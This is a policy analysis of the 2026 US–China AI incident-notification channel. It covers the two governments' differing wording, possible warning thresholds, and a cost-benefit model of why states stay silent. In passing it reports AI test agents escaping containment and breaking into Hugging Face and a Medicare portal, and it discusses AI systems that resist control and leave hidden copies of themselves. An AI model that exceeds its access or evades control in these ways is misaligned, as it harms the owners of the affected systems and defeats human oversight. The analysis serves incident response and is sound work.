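American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (July 2026) described talks planned for September as the first on AI under the Trump administration.

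Those talks followed from a summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had confirmed it informally.

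Economic officials then negotiated the channel. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as a trade consultation in which the teams also discussed AI. China's commerce ministry later said that He and Bessent would lead the AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

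This arrangement gives the channel senior backing in both capitals but also ties it to trade disputes. *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, reports that Washington tightened China's access to AI technology days before the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the people responsible for the AI channel will also be handling the dispute over tariffs and chips.

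In his New York speech of 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times. China's public summary of the September agreement had not listed either subject.

After the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese government announced that both sides would cooperate more on AI, but Bloomberg reported no rules for the channel. Bessent said the day after the meeting that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA, no written statement mentioned this agreement. United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. It is unclear whether they met that day or what they decided.

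### The two governments' wording

The White House published its version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the passage on AI. China's foreign ministry published its version the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council, China's cabinet, used the same words about AI, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

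| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Agreement on the name | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

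The difference in names could affect which systems the channel covers. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, as Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did in an essay on 22 November. If the word had that meaning in the agreement, the channel would exclude every system in use today, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The Trump administration uses the term as a replacement for "artificial intelligence", not in that sense. But the White House wrote that the leaders would use it for "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure could argue that an older or smaller model did not qualify. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry avoided a quarrel by saying it respected the American wording while continuing to use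 its own.

According to the Chinese statement, the two militaries also want to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) covered the memorandum together with the AI channel, but the two appear to be separate projects. Neither government has said whether a warning about a malfunctioning military AI system would go through the AI channel or the military one.

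### Misuse, loss of control or both

In May the two governments were mainly discussing misuse. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the delegations planned a protocol to stop non-state actors from exploiting advanced models. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) said both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs.

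By September, Bessent's description had broadened. After the New York talks, he told reporters that the United States had proposed mutual notification of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення* (2026), which drew on a report by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. That would cover dangerous incidents whether or not anyone intended them. The Hugging Face breach in July may explain the change, although Bessent is not known to have said so.

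The evidence that he specifically meant uncontrolled agents is weaker. The News International reported that he had named both AI agents and malicious actors as sources of cyber threats, but LB.ua's account of the New York remarks mentions neither. The word "agents" alone would not show that he had loss of control in mind, since a criminal could be directing an AI agent.

The September announcements do not mention the causes of incidents, which leaves room for a threshold that applies regardless of cause. But the two governments probably left causes out because they were agreeing on as little as possible, and either could still try to narrow the channel when they negotiate the details.

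Bessent's later description is narrower in a different way, because he mentioned only notices from each government about its own models. Nothing he said rules out a request in the other direction, from a victim's government trying to identify an agent, but officials should provide for such requests explicitly.

### What the governments have left open

Suppose a company in Shanghai discovers on a Saturday night that one of its test agents has entered the billing system of a hospital group in Ohio. The agent has read some files, and nobody knows yet whether it has changed any.

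| Open question | Public answer so far | What someone would have to decide that night |
|---|---|---|
| Role of companies | None | Whether the company must tell Beijing at all |
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents | Whether entering a hospital's system is serious if no patient is known to be at risk |
| Contact points | None | Which Chinese agency should call which American one |
| Deadline | Bessent spoke of swift notice but gave no number of hours | Whether to call at once or wait for the company's engineers |
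| Contents | None | Whether to identify the company and the route its agent used |
| Duties after an alert | None | Whether Beijing must have the agent stopped, and whether Washington must reply |

Chinese rules probably would not require the company to report the break-in, because the damaged network belongs to someone else. If the company reported it anyway, it would have difficulty choosing an agency. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies or pairs of bodies with a role in governing advanced AI, including the Treasury, the State Department, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI centre. None is clearly responsible for working with another country to reduce risks. Responsibility in China is also divided among ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and the military.

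Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, so a Chinese official might call the Treasury to report an incident. The Treasury does not defend hospital networks and would have to find the agency that does. Trump promised in September to appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI Force", according to LB.ua. These changes could eventually provide a single American contact, or they could add another agency that Chinese officials might have to consider.

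The governments may have answered some of these questions without publishing the answers. They could have exchanged telephone numbers and kept them private, since a flood of false alarms could block the line. But companies cannot follow a secret rule, and the engineers in Shanghai need to know whom to call in their own country and which events to report.

### What specialists expect

Specialists who spoke to VOA disagree about which incidents should start the process. Triolo, the consultant who wants domestic reporting rules to come first, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. The Ohio break-in would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard,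 officials could wait to report the Ohio break-in until the billing system failed.

Triolo's trigger could produce a great many notices, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has had to inform. Chan's would produce few enough for officials to take each one seriously, but it would probably have excluded both the Medicare breach and the one at Hugging Face. It could also delay a warning until after the harm had occurred, unless "harm" included harm that officials reasonably feared.

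Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, instead divides incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This is a sensible way to decide who should investigate, but the Ohio hospital could not tell in the first hours whether it was dealing with a criminal or a runaway test.

Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could run the channel from the countries' existing AI safety institutes or from new regulators. Such staff would understand a message about a misbehaving agent better than Treasury officials and be less involved with tariffs. He thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that its survival depends on how well the two governments protect sensitive information.

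Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have reasons to guard what they know. McGuire still thinks a dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

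His argument is stronger against sharing test methods than against sending warnings. To warn the Ohio hospital, Beijing would have to reveal which system the agent had entered and how to shut it out, but not how the company trained the model. Even so, Beijing would be admitting in the first warning that a Chinese company had lost track of its agent, and it might fear that Washington would use the admission to justify further restrictions on Chinese technology.

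### Is the channel only symbolic?

So far the channel has added little. Officials in the two governments could already telephone each other, and no published rule obliges either side to report anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps. It also summarises Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack unless the two share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

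There are also political reasons for doubt. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who supports dialogue but insists that it must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Because the administration distrusts international rules, it may be content with a channel that has none.

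Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains in a commentary that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion. The centre fears that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue, but it thinks the Hugging Face breach has made regular contact more important.

The best reply to the sceptics is that contact can come before detailed rules. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. They published their article hours before the White House released its fact sheet, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI. Their advice still applies after the announcement, because talking will become a habit only if the two governments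 use the agreed line.

Other specialists have similarly low expectations for the next meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with sharing non-sensitive technical information, although distrust could slow even that. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones.

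Even without a written duty to notify, contact should work when the sender needs help. If an American company's AI agent were still spreading through Chinese hospitals, Washington would have an urgent reason to call. China could disconnect systems that the company could not reach, and an early explanation might stop Beijing from treating the event as an attack.

The channel is much less likely to work when the incident is over and the victim has not noticed. In a case like the Medicare breach, the source state would embarrass itself by calling and gain little. A state is likely to give warning in such cases only if it has a clear duty to do so by a deadline. The sceptics are right about these cases, which may well be more common, but they underrate how much a known telephone number could help in an emergency.

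The American and Russian risk reduction centres often exchange agreed routine notices but have rarely been used for cyber incidents, which suggests a way to test this judgement. If the AI channel carries no routine messages by the end of 2027, the sceptics will have a much stronger case. The best evidence against them would be a notice that embarrassed the country that sent it. If any of the organisations that OpenAI contacted are in China, the United States already has an incident it could report through the channel as practice.

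Gilad Abiri raises a different objection in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. Incident notices come only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He is right that a warning cannot undo the first break-in, though it can protect the next victim. The two governments could start on Abiri's question with Bessent's plan to compare testing methods. That plan would have covered the agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches only if it extended to models still in training or internal testing.

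### Countries outside the channel

A channel between two states gives no other country a right to a warning. Suppose a Chinese company's agent, running on rented servers in Singapore, disrupts a hospital in Jakarta. China would have no evident reason to use the channel, because no American system or model is involved. If it told the United States anyway, American officials might hesitate to warn Indonesia for fear of breaking a confidence, so the United States could know about the danger before Indonesia did.

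Bessent claimed that Iranian hackers used a Chinese model in attacks on French refrigerators. If he was right, this was a similar case, because the model came from a member of the channel but the victim, France, was not a member.

Australia had a different problem in 2026. As a close American ally, it already had many ways to reach Washington, but the US government may have had no information to pass on. A duty on American companies to report break-ins abroad would have helped Australia more than a hotline.

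Other countries could still gain from the channel indirectly. If the United States and China make their companies report incidents for the channel, the offices that receive those reports could also warn countries such as Australia or Indonesia. Starting with two states makes sense because they are the leading AI powers, many serious incidents are likely to involve a model from one of them, and two governments can agree on a format faster than 193 can. The benefit to other countries depends on each office having permission to warn any affected country, which neither government has promised.

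If every other member of the United Nations wanted its own line to both Washington and Beijing, the two governments would have to maintain 383 lines, including the one between them. If a central body relayed warnings instead, as the IAEA does after nuclear accidents, each of the 193 members would need only one line. Such a body could also help countries that cannot analyse an incident themselves, and Gomez and colleagues' "alert" tier seems well suited to this.

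Several forums could discuss such a body. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN brought all its member states to Geneva in 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, within weeks of a G7 summit in France that AI executives attended. These meetings include countries that the bilateral channel leaves out, but periodic conferences cannot relay urgent warnings, and governments could at most use them to agree on who should.

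The United States would probably resist, since it has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Passing on warnings is very different from controlling the technology, but Kratsios worries about where such arrangements lead. As a smaller step, Washington and Beijing could promise to send a third country the details it needs to protect its systems whenever either learns of a danger to them, withholding the source if necessary. Both could do this through their existing cybersecurity contacts, without a new institution.

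## When to notify: one threshold for events whose cause is unknown

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said publicly which AI incidents would oblige it to warn the other. A cause-neutral threshold would settle this by what an event has done or could do, without requiring anyone to know who or what caused it. The argument for it has three premises:

- early evidence often does not show the cause;
- waiting to learn the cause is costly;
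- the first protective steps are much the same whatever the cause turns out to be.

If all three are true, a government that holds back a warning while it investigates the cause loses time and gains little.

### What the early evidence shows

Victims often cannot tell what caused an incident. Hugging Face knew within days that an autonomous agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was or whether a person was directing it. Similarly, players in the RAND exercise described by Smith and colleagues had to respond to the attack in the first turn and learned only in the second, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The designers chose that interval, so it isn't evidence of how long a real investigation would take.

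Developers usually know more about the cause than victims do. Anthropic could see people approving each stage of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. OpenAI knew by 21 July 2026 that nobody had told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The premise that the cause is unknown is therefore true mainly of victims, and of events involving open-weight models, which may leave no records with any developer. The argument for one threshold is narrower as a result, but it still holds, because a sender that knows the cause can use a threshold that does not depend on the cause.

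A threshold for an AI channel cannot ignore causes completely, or it would cover every cyberattack. Gomez and colleagues put AI causation first in their eight-criterion test for international escalation, although they allow for different levels of confidence. They leave out intent because officials can rarely determine it when they first sort incidents and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. When they tried the test on ten incidents, it excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. That may have been the right result, but a hospital under attack from an unidentified program might not be able to confirm AI involvement either, so a reasonable suspicion should be enough.

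### What a delay costs

Delay does the most harm while an event is spreading. One of the suspected ShinyHunters break-ins took about three hours. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers for a national crisis, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

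These exercises support agreeing on a threshold in advance, but not specifically a cause-neutral one. The players knew from the scenario that criminals were responsible, and they still argued about whether the attacks were serious enough to count as a crisis. A cause-neutral threshold would not settle that argument unless governments also defined severity.

A deadline in hours suits events that are still spreading or that involve stolen passwords that still work. A few days would be enough for most others. If an agent has stopped and nobody can still use what it took, spending a day checking the facts does little harm and may prevent a false alarm. If the sender suspects the receiving government of involvement, an early notice may help the attackers.

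### When the responses diverge

Suppose an agent is moving through hospital networks in Chile and Peru from rented servers in Canada. The hospitals should disconnect the affected machines, replace passwords and preserve their logs, whether or not a person is directing the agent. Canada's decisions depend much more on the cause.

| Decision | If a criminal is directing the agent | If nobody is directing it |
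|---|---|---|
| The rented servers | Police may want to watch them briefly to identify the gang | Copy the evidence if that is quick, then shut them down |
| The AI model | Close the gang's accounts and let other customers continue | Consider stopping every copy with the same fault |
| Publicity | Keep the investigation quiet | Tell other operators what to look for |
| Ending the danger | Arrest the gang or cut off its access | Search for surviving copies of the agent |

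Canadian police and the hospitals could disagree over the servers within an hour. The police might lose track of the gang if the server company cut off the agent too soon, while the hospitals would want the attack to stop immediately. The three governments could agree beforehand that when lives are at risk, the company cuts off the agent first and the police work from preserved records.

The third premise is therefore true of the victim's defences throughout the attack, but it may be true of the source state's actions for only a few hours. It is not true of diplomacy, where the RAND players' choices depended on whom they suspected. But the players also wanted a single plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, whoever was responsible.

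Sorting events into misuse and loss of control on the first day would not always give responders the right plan either. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher argues that catastrophic losses of control need two kinds of response. If many agents competing for energy or money drain a vital system faster than people can react, he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. If a single system is deliberately resisting human control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly drastic steps, because the system will adapt and may leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. He is writing about events far worse than any so far, but the distinction could also matter in smaller ones. Restarting a network might end a runaway interaction between agents but fail to stop an agent that has hidden a copy elsewhere.

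### One channel, a shared entry point or two channels

The premises support a common rule for the first warning, but not a common procedure for everything that follows. Governments could organise the work in three ways:

- **A single channel:** the same office and procedure handle every event from the first warning to the final report.
- **A shared entry point:** one office receives every warning under one threshold, then passes the case to police, AI engineers or both.
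- **Two channels:** the sender decides whether an event is misuse or loss of control and contacts the corresponding office.

How well each would work depends partly on how hard alignment is.

| Design | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | Adequate, because most cases need police and network defenders | Poor, because police requests and urgent engineering questions compete for the same staff |
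| Shared entry point | Good, because frequent misuse reports keep staff in practice for rare losses of control | Good, if each government has enough engineers to take over cases quickly |
| Two channels | Poor, because the loss-of-control line is rarely used | Mixed, because both lines have experienced staff but more callers choose the wrong one |

If alignment is easy, a separate line for loss of control might go unused for months. The US risk reduction centre has rarely handled cyber notices, but its staff also had nuclear notices to handle. If alignment is hard, losses of control would be common enough to justify their own specialists, but there would also be more agents whose behaviour nobody could explain at first, so senders would choose the wrong line more often.

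The best reason to have two channels is trust. Two governments that accuse each other of hacking might still answer a line reserved for systems that have escaped control, because using it would not imply an accusation. They might stop using a combined line after a dispute over espionage. But a government could also use the loss-of-control line to disguise its own attack, and a victim would not know which line to use for an unexplained agent. If the rules required it to use both, the two lines would have the same threshold and their operators would have to compare messages, so the lines would in effect share one entry point.

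A shared entry point can keep some of that trust if it carries only warnings and technical requests and leaves accusations to diplomats. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement is a precedent, since it put accidental, unauthorised and unexplained nuclear incidents under one duty to notify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026), a review of incident reporting in nine US industries, also supports separating accidents from attacks later. It found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, because people report less to an office that can punish them. Wei and Heim add that sharing details of a security flaw can help attackers, whereas sharing details of a safety hazard is essential for learning from it. Their study does not cover incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so it is a better guide to handling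 accidents than attacks.

A shared entry point is most likely to fail at the handover. Services Australia received OpenAI's warning and did not pass it on for days. To prevent such delays, the duty officer should remain responsible for a case until a named person elsewhere accepts it. Police and engineers should be able to work on the same case, since an extortionist's AI agent may keep attacking after he has lost control of it.

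### What published proposals use as a trigger

Researchers have proposed several triggers for reporting AI incidents, mostly for companies reporting to their own governments. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Alejandro Ortega would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, arguing that the model does not threaten national security. The case might claim that the model cannot help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws in a realistic setting. Any event that weakened such a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours.

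Ortega's trigger works for both misuse and loss of control, and it includes near misses. But he applies it only to models the public can use, so it would not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. He notes that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use too. A foreign hospital could not apply the trigger, because it would not know what the developer had claimed. A developer could also reduce the number of reportable incidents by making fewer or vaguer claims, unless an official reviewed them.

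Wei and Heim define an incident by its effects, as an event that caused or could have caused harm, and do not present this definition as ready for use in a law. They also describe how badly written thresholds fail. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. When rules on car defects were vague, manufacturers told the regulator that faults were not related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for those same faults. An AI agreement should therefore avoid broad exemptions, such as one for tests or for anything a company calls research.

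Gomez and colleagues would escalate three kinds of event immediately, before anyone confirms harm: theft of a model's weights, loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that these cases leave little time to intervene and that nobody can see the whole path from the first sign to the harm. Other events must reach at least the fourth of five severity levels and require international coordination to contain, or threaten irreversible harm across borders. A near miss that reveals a danger to other developers or countries leads to an alert.

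Their test escalated the GTG-1002 campaign at once, so it can catch state-sponsored misuse without a finding about intent. But the researchers tried it on only ten incidents and acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. The trigger for loss of developer control also requires information that a victim seldom has, so a government that can see only the attack would have to rely on severity and spread.

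Somani and colleagues propose starting with loss of control itself. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting it, that developers practise their escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. They found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best, so an agreed definition may take years. Governments could adopt a cause-neutral threshold for warnings in the meantime.

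IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out graded warning levels instead of a single threshold. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in use, Level 4 includes measurable harm or evidence that a system is strategically hiding its behaviour, and Level 5 means control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. These levels could help a government decide how many officials to alert. They are harder to use for a first warning, because officials must already suspect loss of control before they consult the scale. The middle levels also refer to systems in production, so it is unclear where agents that escape from a test belong. However, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the Hugging Face breach as one of its indications.

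*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how TC260, a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee, has adopted for AI the four-phase emergency system that China uses for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. The paper suggests adding tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds for their results and safety measures planned in advance. Crossing a capability threshold would show that a model could do great harm but would not show that an incident had happened. It could still help a duty officer decide how seriously to take a report about that model.

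### An illustrative test

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends reporting criteria that are broad enough for unforeseen dangers but narrow enough to be manageable. Governments could try to meet both aims with four questions, similar to those in Annex 2 of the health regulations:

1. **Severity:** Has the event seriously harmed people or an essential service, or could it have done so?
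2. **Reach:** Has it affected people or systems in another state, or is it likely to?
3. **Stopping:** Is the activity continuing without anyone being able to stop it promptly? "Not known" counts as yes.
4. **Novelty:** Does it reveal a danger that other states are unlikely to have prepared for?

A state would send an urgent warning if it answered yes on reach and on at least one other question. Annex 2 accepts any two yes answers, but other states have nothing to protect against immediately if an AI event has no likely effect abroad. Gomez and colleagues rejected novelty as a separate criterion because novelty alone does not justify escalation. Under this threshold, novelty counts only when the event also reaches another country.

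| Case | Severe | Reaches abroad | Hard to stop | New | Urgent warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent of unknown origin is encrypting hospital records in two countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Near miss: a company's agent reaches a foreign hospital's oxygen controls, but an engineer disconnects it before it changes anything | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Internal test: on 5 July 2026 OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No |
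| On 12 August 2026 OpenAI has a record of the Medicare breach | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A gang sends AI-written scam emails to five countries and opens a new account whenever a developer closes one | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A chatbot gives harmful advice to distressed users in many countries | Unclear in any single case | Yes | No | No | No |

The hospital cases come out correctly. In the near miss, the agent has stopped, but other hospitals may have the same controls.

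Leaving out the internal test is a serious omission. OpenAI's staff thought they had contained the agents on 5 July, and agents from the resumed tests broke into Hugging Face six days later. A more suspicious official might have judged that the agents were likely to reach other countries, since one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent get onto the internet in May. But if every failed test required an international warning, most warnings would be about events that never left the company. A better rule would set a lower threshold for telling the company's own government, which could then check for suspicious activity outside the company.

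The scam emails should not trigger notification, because police already deal with such fraud. Requiring every event to be severe would exclude them, but it would also exclude the Medicare breach. It would be better to limit the question about stopping to activity that is still entering new systems, which would exclude the emails but still cover an agent spreading between hospitals.

The Medicare breach meets the threshold only because it was new for an agent doing ordinary research to break into a government system. After several similar breaches, another would no longer count as new. That would keep the channel from filling up with minor cases, but the owners of those systems would still need to change their passwords. The developer should therefore tell the owner of any system its agents enter without permission, even when governments do not need to notify each other.

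The chatbot case shows a different weakness in the test, because the harm has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If officials considered each conversation separately, they might never send a warning. If they counted the conversations together, they would have to send one every week. Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring such harms against a baseline and reporting abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud. Health and consumer agencies should do that work, and they do not need an emergency line for it.

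### The sender's decision

Even a good test fails if a government that should send a warning gains more by staying silent. A simple model shows when this happens. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm without a warning, *c* the loss from notifying, *s* the harm the warning would prevent at home and *r* the harm it would prevent abroad. The model assumes a warning works if the other state receives it.

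The expected benefit to both states together is *p*(*s* + *r*), so notification is worthwhile for them jointly if *p*(*s* + *r*) > *c*. A sender that considers only its own interests will notify if *ps* > *c*.

| Invented values | Both states gain if *p* is above | The sender gains if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 2, *s* = 10, *r* = 40 | 2/50 = 0.04 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| *c* = 2, *s* = 2, *r* = 40 | 2/42, or about 0.05 | 2/2 = 1 |

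The values in the first row could represent an agent that is spreading in both countries. The sender has a lot to lose at home and may need the other government's help to stop the agent. The sender will still stay silent if the probability of harm is between 4 and 20 per cent, even though a warning would benefit the two countries as a whole. At 10 per cent, for example, a warning would spare the sender an expected loss of 1 and the other state an expected loss of 4, but the sender would lose 2 by giving it.

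In the second row, most of the harm would be abroad. The sender gains only if *p* is greater than 1, which is impossible, so it never has a selfish reason to warn. The Medicare breach fit this case once the agent had stopped, because the portal's owner was in Australia and OpenAI's home government had little to lose.

Both rows can include misuse and loss of control. The sender is in the first row when criminals attack both countries and in the second when they attack only foreigners. If alignment is hard, more events might fall in the first row, because a fault in a widely used model would also threaten the sender's own hospitals and companies. A government's own espionage fits neither row. A warning would end an operation the government values, so *s* could be negative, and the government may regard harm to its rival as a benefit.

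Penalties for reporting raise *c*. Suppose other countries respond to a notice by banning the developer's products, which raises *c* from 2 to 6. With *s* = 10, the sender's threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.60. If the ban only destroys trade, the joint threshold also rises, from 0.04 to 0.12. If the penalty is instead a payment to the affected state, one country gains what the other loses, so the joint threshold stays at 0.04, but the sender still has the same reason not to report.

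The evidence that penalties deter reporting comes mostly from individuals and companies. Wei and Heim report that both commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Governments have different worries, but some may be just as strong. Officials in the FlowGPT exercises saw that acting against a company their government had funded would mean admitting a failure of governance.

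Penalties for silence have the opposite effect. Let *q* be the probability that the other state discovers that the sender stayed silent, and *f* the penalty if it does. The sender will notify if *ps* + *qf* > *c*. In the second row of the table, a penalty of 4 and a 50 per cent chance of discovery would make notification worthwhile for any *p* above zero. If the chance of discovery were only 10 per cent, *p* would have to exceed 0.8. Requests for verification would therefore help most where victims are least likely to discover an event themselves, provided that the answers are honest or other evidence can expose a lie.

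Reciprocity can also close the gap. In the example with *p* = 0.10, the sender loses 1 by giving a warning and the receiver gains 4. If each country is the sender once and the receiver once, each has a net gain of 3. This bargain works best when the two countries expect similar numbers of incidents. A country whose companies run most of the powerful agents would send more warnings than it received, and might ask for something else in return.

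The model is better for comparing incentives than for deciding whether to notify during an incident. A duty officer will not know *p*, and a sender can rarely estimate the damage in another country's networks. That is a reason to agree on plain questions beforehand instead of asking each officer to calculate whether a warning is worthwhile.

### Alert overload

At the joint threshold of 0.04, 24 out of every 25 warnings would concern harm that would not have happened. The model treats this as acceptable because 25 warnings cost 50 and prevent one loss of 50. But the receiver also needs time to check each warning. If that adds 3 to the cost of a warning, raising it from 2 to 5, the joint threshold rises to 5/50, or 0.10. If staff become so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one, that warning loses most of its value.

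Near misses could produce a large number of notifications. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in health care occur up to 300 times as often as events that cause harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA would spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory cyber-incident reports. These figures come from domestic systems that collect far more reports than a channel between two governments would, but they show why governments should not report every near miss as an emergency.

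Some false reports may also be deliberate. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), drawing on the views of 23 academic and industry experts, warns of attacks on the reporting process itself. An attacker could hide a real intrusion among thousands of invented ones. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools that would let agents file incident reports themselves, and filters against floods of spurious ones. Such reports may help a developer notice trouble, but only national contact points should be able to send them to a foreign government, and only after a person has read them.

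Governments should also agree on what counts as one event. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, since the same fault may recur in many deployments of one model. If an agent enters 60 companies through the same flaw, one notice with an updated list of affected companies is more useful than 60 notices. European financial firms already have to group computer incidents that share a root cause, according to Gomez and colleagues.

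However, cutting the number of warnings too far would be a mistake, because automated monitors miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A victim's odd-looking report may be the only sign of an event the developer has missed. After a year, the two governments could count how many urgent warnings led the receiver to change a password, disconnect a machine or take some other action. If almost none did, the threshold would be too low.

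### Strategic silence

A government that wants to hide an event can exploit any threshold that depends on judgement. It can decide that the harm was not severe, that the agent was unlikely to cross a border or that engineers could have stopped it. It can also avoid asking the company questions it does not want answered. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed may also be reluctant to report them.

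A cause-neutral threshold makes silence somewhat harder to excuse, because a government cannot say that it is still investigating who was responsible. It may also make sending a notice less embarrassing. If the agreement requires a warning whenever an agent is spreading through foreign hospitals, an official can send one because the rule requires it, without admitting fault. This effect would be strongest if both governments regularly sent notices about minor events.

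The agreement could also require each contact point to keep a dated record of events it considered and decided not to report, along with its answers to the four questions. If the other state later discovered one of these events, it could ask for the record and see whether the decision was reasonable at the time. A government could falsify the record or refuse to hand it over. But an official deciding whether to stay silent would know that someone might eventually check, and a refusal would give the other state reason to trust later denials less.

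A government would still not report its own espionage while the operation was under control. If it lost control of the agent, *s* could become positive, because the agent might threaten the government's own networks, or the other state might mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. Even a sender that cared only about itself would then have a reason to warn the other state.

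## What to tell the other state, and how to protect it

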